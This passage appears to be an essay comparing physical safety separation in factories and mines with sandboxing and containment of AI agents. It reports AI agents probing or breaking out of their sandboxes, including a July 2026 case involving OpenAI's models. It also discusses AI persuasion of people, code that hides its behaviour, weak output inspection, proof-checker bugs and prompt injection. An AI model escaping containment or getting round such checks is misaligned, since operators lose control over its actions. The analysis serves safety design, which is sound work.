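Even operators who understand the danger have a financial reason to open their boundaries. Suppose there are 20 operators, and each one that opens earns an extra $5 million a year but adds $0.4 million to every operator's expected losses from a crisis. An operator that opens alone gains $4.6 million. If all 20 open, each earns $5 million but expects to lose $8 million, so all are worse off than if they had stayed closed. Voluntary restraint will probably fail here because operators that stay closed cannot offset the risk added by those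 that open.

Governments could require all banks to refuse to convert currency from unregistered agent markets. They already license banks, and most large sums eventually reach one. Tomašev and colleagues mention the stricter option of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. Cryptocurrency and payment in computing time would still offer ways around either rule, but they would be inconvenient for a shop that wanted dollars.

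The objection is therefore persuasive against a general agent economy that relies on its owners' goodwill, but weaker against a market with one operator and a narrow task, such as the campus energy system. The university could decide what its agents may buy, pay the electricity bill itself and never let them exchange credits for cash.

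## Where the comparison between physical and digital separation fails

Physical separation relies on properties of machines that nobody had to design. A robot arm can't hurt anyone beyond its reach, it doesn't look for gaps in the fence, and the car bodies that leave its cell do nothing by themselves. Whether AI agents have similar properties depends heavily on what they are for.

The table shows whether each of three uses meets seven such conditions. In the first, an agent writes a mathematical proof on a disconnected computer, and a simple program checks the proof. In the second, an agent writes software in a sandbox that can fetch packages from the internet. In the third, a personal assistant can use its owner's email and bank account.

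| Condition | Isolated proof writer | Programming agent in a sandbox | Assistant with its owner's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs contact and fades with distance | In part | In part | No |
| The machine does not look for a way out | In part | In part | In part |
| What leaves the zone is inert | Mostly | No | No |
| Stopping is safe | Yes | Yes, unless it changes live systems | No |
| People and machines are easy to tell apart | Yes | Yes | No |
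| One owner controls the site | Yes | In part | No |
| Somebody notices an intrusion before it does harm | In part | In part | No |

Physical sites don't always meet these conditions either. Railways can't control everyone who lives beside the track, and many of the workers killed by robots had entered the robot's cell for maintenance. But a typical factory or driverless metro meets most of the conditions easily.

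### Harm that does not fade

Software needs a connection, rather than physical contact, to cause harm. A computer with no connections is therefore a little like a robot that nobody can reach, and to that extent the first condition holds.

Distance gives no protection once computers are connected. A signal in optical fibre travels 20,000 km, halfway around the world, in about a tenth of a second, and the file it carries arrives unchanged. If 100,000 computers install a flawed package, the flaw is as serious on the last as on the first. Designers of digital boundaries therefore can't rely on a separation distance, and have to remove connections or restrict what passes through them.

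### A machine that looks for gaps

An AI agent can have a task to finish and a boundary in the way, like the hurried worker who bypasses an interlock.

An agent's incentive to leave its sandbox depends on its task. An agent that summarises documents it already has gains nothing by leaving, but one that cannot finish its task inside may start to probe the boundary. OpenAI's models broke through theirs in July 2026. Operators can reduce the incentive by supplying what the task requires, much as a factory puts lubrication points outside the fence so that workers have less reason to enter, but they can rarely foresee everything the agent will need.

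### Products that act on people and computers

An agent produces information, which takes effect through whatever receives it. Computers run code, other agents may follow instructions hidden in text, and people may believe an argument. Iron ore, by contrast, stays inert after it leaves the mine, and a car body keeps its shape while an inspector measures it against its drawings.

Code is the most direct case, because a program can pass every test and then do something different on a certain date. Physical products can rarely do this unless they contain software, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company admitted in 2015 that the cars' software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. Reading the code is slower than testing it. If a reviewer can check 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 10,000 lines a day, each day's output needs about 33 hours of review.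 Automatic scanners also have a theoretical limit, because Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will ever take a given action, such as deleting a file.

Text can influence people even when every computer involved is secure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this effect, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

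The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI.

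In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21p over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased it by 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

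The effect also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the human persuaders. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The study shows that reading an AI's messages is a form of exposure, which a sandbox does not reduce if it lets the messages out. It does not establish that an agent would try to talk a supervisor into opening a boundary, or that it would succeed, because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them.

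Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages could work somewhat like limiting the force of a robot arm. It would weaken each contact but not prevent it, since even the restricted AI moved opinions by about 10 points. It would also make the AI less useful to people who want a long answer quickly.

Knowledge can have effects even when it is correct and nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital information, that the company's AI model had helped find. Leiden University (2026), where one of HAWK's designers is a professor, describes HAWK as an experimental system meant to withstand future quantum computers. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography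 blog. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce an attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

No working system relied on HAWK, so the discovery put nobody's data at risk. A similar discovery about a widely used method could be dangerous even if the agent that made it never left its sandbox.

### What inspection can catch

Operators can inspect whatever leaves a sandbox, and some checks work well. Software can confirm that a file has the right size and format, search it for passwords and known malicious code, and run a program's tests. All of these checks look for something that somebody specified in advance.

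Inspection is a much weaker way to tell whether text is true. In the persuasion study, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a person needed three minutes for each claim, checking a 14-minute conversation would take almost two hours. The inspector would also have to read the persuasive text.

Another problem is that most of a filter's alarms can be false when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 999 harmless ones. Reviewers will find nothing wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms and may stop looking carefully. If the harmful output that gets through is a program, it can be copied to any number of computers.

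### Actions left half done

When a robot arm halts during a weld, the unfinished part stays inside the cell, but an agent that halts may leave unfinished work in other people's systems. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer. If the invoicing service doesn't reply in time, the agent cannot tell whether the invoice exists. Starting again may bill the customer twice, and stopping may leave an obligation unmet.

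Failing to find the invoice may not mean the first request failed, because it could still be in transit. If the agent then sends a second request, both can go through. The driverless trucks that moved off unexpectedly during a recovery posed a similar danger because their old orders were still pending. Some services prevent duplicates by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring repeats with the same key, but only until the key expires.

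A more general remedy comes from databases, which can group several changes into a transaction that either happens completely or not at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to agents, using a holiday booking as an example. The flight reservation is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately but holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight cannot be booked, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that also holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole task.

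Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail customer-service tasks, with a deliberately severe 30% chance of a fault in each call to an outside tool. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while most of the alternatives completed two at most. A simpler method that replays the agent's work from a saved point completed 16. In another test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 valid ones.

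These results depend on someone labelling every action correctly. If a developer marks a bank transfer as reversible and it isn't, the system sends it immediately. Holding back an email also doesn't work when the next step depends on a reply. Other people can see a reservation and act on it before it is cancelled. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work becomes harder when other agents' actions are mixed in with it.

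Few systems offer even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises one earlier system for using a language model to find the action that undoes each step, because the model may invent one.

Handing the task to a person is sometimes the safest outcome. Zhu and colleagues gave two AI models a planning program that recommended what to do after a fault. With this advice, the models reached a certified safe completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 without it, but the other 28 were still unresolved. An operator who stops an agent therefore needs a list of its pending actions as well as a stop button. Stopping is safe for agents that only read, calculate or write drafts, but not for agents that make payments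 or change live systems.

### Identity and ownership

A laser scanner may mistake a cart for a person, but then the robot only stops unnecessarily. Online, mistakes about identity can do harm either by shutting out a real person or by letting an agent act as one. People posed as agents on Moltbook, and an assistant with its owner's password can pass as its owner wherever that password works. Companies can manage the problem internally by giving every agent its own account and forbidding staff to share theirs.

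A mine's owner controls the roads, the trucks and the gate. A sandbox's developer has similar control over its own computers, but less over the package server's suppliers or an outside testing partner. A shopping agent works almost entirely on systems owned by shops, banks and delivery companies. Each company sets its own rules, and no single operator decides how permeable the overall separation is.

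### Noticing in time

A digitally monitored agent can usually do a lot between detection and response, unlike a machine behind a correctly placed light curtain. If a person takes half an hour to respond to an alert, an agent sending ten requests a second will send 18,000 in that time. The incidents disclosed in summer 2026 took between three days and about seven months to discover.

Discovering harm late can sometimes still help. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent transfer the next day, but nobody can make someone forget a secret. Harmful actions are easiest to stop in time when every action has to pass through one gateway that can block it before it takes effect, though the gateway still has to identify which actions are harmful.

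### Where digital separation works well

Some uses of AI meet most of the conditions. For example, an agent might test 1,024 pump designs in a simulation and report only the number of the best one. That narrow output carries 10 bits of information. A 6,000-character report, at 8 bits per character, has room for 48,000 bits, which is enough for a malicious program or a persuasive argument. The agent could still pick a bad design, so engineers should test the pump before they install it. Many narrow outputs can also add up to a long message if somebody keeps and combines them.

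Another kind of control is the data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction, often with a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other. A power station can use one to send readings to head office without giving attackers a route back to its controls.

A one-way link into an AI agent delivers data and prevents leaks, but the agent needs another way to return its answer. A one-way link out of the agent lets the answer leave and keeps strangers' instructions out. It also makes it harder for the agent to hack other systems, because the agent receives no replies and can't adjust its next attempt. With either link, the answer itself can still be harmful.

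Separation works particularly well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can run the HAWK attack for a few hours against a weakened version of the system and see whether it recovers the key. On the same day, Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack would take 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it, and experts have to study the argument instead. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

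### A proof written in isolation

Suppose a company has a program that compresses files, and it wants proof that the program never loses data. In symbols, unpack(pack(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*. The company could proceed as follows:

1. An engineer writes the theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and keeps it in a file that the agent cannot change.
2. The agent works in a sandbox without a network connection and may try anything it likes.
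3. Only the proof leaves. A tool called comparator builds it in a second sandbox, because Lean files can contain code that runs during the build.
4. Outside that sandbox, comparator gives the proof to Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each logical step. Comparator also confirms that the proof is of the engineer's theorem and uses only permitted assumptions.
5. The company keeps the verdict and ignores any comments the agent wrote.

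The agent doesn't have to be honest or competent, since the kernel should reject a bad proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

The theorem may not express what the company wanted, so a person still has to judge whether it is the right one. For example, a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies unpack(pack(*x*)) = *x*, although it compresses nothing.

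The checker may also have a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, according to the developers' account, which a forum user, skybrian, quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The developers released a fix an hour after his report.

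The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even against comparator. An independent checker called nanoda lacked this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Developers have fixed both. Comparator can run nanoda as a second check, but the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leave it switched off. A company that relies on AI-written proofs should switch it on.

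A valid proof also covers only what its theorem describes. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports tests of lean-zip, a compression program with such proofs, that found two problems the proofs did not cover. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error in Lean's own supporting software, and a separate flaw in lean-zip's archive reader could stop it from working.

Finally, a true theorem can affect the outside world. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced new results about lattices, mathematical structures that underlie several encryption standards. The company shared them on 16 November with specialists, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. The main result is a quantum attack, but against the current US standards it needs vastly more computation than known attacks. The specialists expect improvements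 and recommend continuing the move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A proof checker would also have accepted a correct proof that broke the standards, so somebody has to decide who sees such a result first.

### From trusted perimeters to checking every request

Computer security has moved away from relying on a single boundary. Companies used to put a firewall around their networks and largely trust whatever was inside, so an attacker who got through could move freely between systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers who pass one checkpoint are then trusted in the boarding area.

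Zero trust, as NIST describes it, assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, so it places checks as close as possible to each file or service. When a user or program asks for access, a policy engine considers its identity, the state of its device, the time and its past behaviour. If the engine approves, an enforcement point opens a connection for that session, with only the access the task requires. A customer-service agent could then open the record of the customer it is helping, but not the other 50,000 records.

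Factories made a similar move from fences to sensors. In both cases, designers replaced one barrier around an area with checks on each encounter, because too much work had to cross the barrier. Neither change is complete. Most industrial robots are still conventional models, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeters. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* offers example systems that organisations can choose to adopt.

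A zero-trust system relies partly on credentials, which an attacker can steal, unlike the physical position that a robot's scanner measures. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human-resources employee's login and computer may still be able to open the employee database. They also warn that software agents may face weaker identity checks than people, and that an attacker could trick an agent into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf.

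A safety sensor stops the robot for anyone who comes too close, whatever their intentions. Zero trust stops requests that break the rules, but an agent can do harm without breaking any. If it is allowed to message customers or deliver programs to clients, it may send a misleading message or a flawed program. The recipients are often outside the organisation, where, as Rose and colleagues note, its internal policies don't apply.

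If a customer-service agent may refund up to £50 per conversation, a prompt injection that works in 1,000 conversations can cost the company £50,000, even though every refund is within the limit. A daily cap of £5,000 would reduce the loss by 90%, but it would also block legitimate refunds once it was reached.
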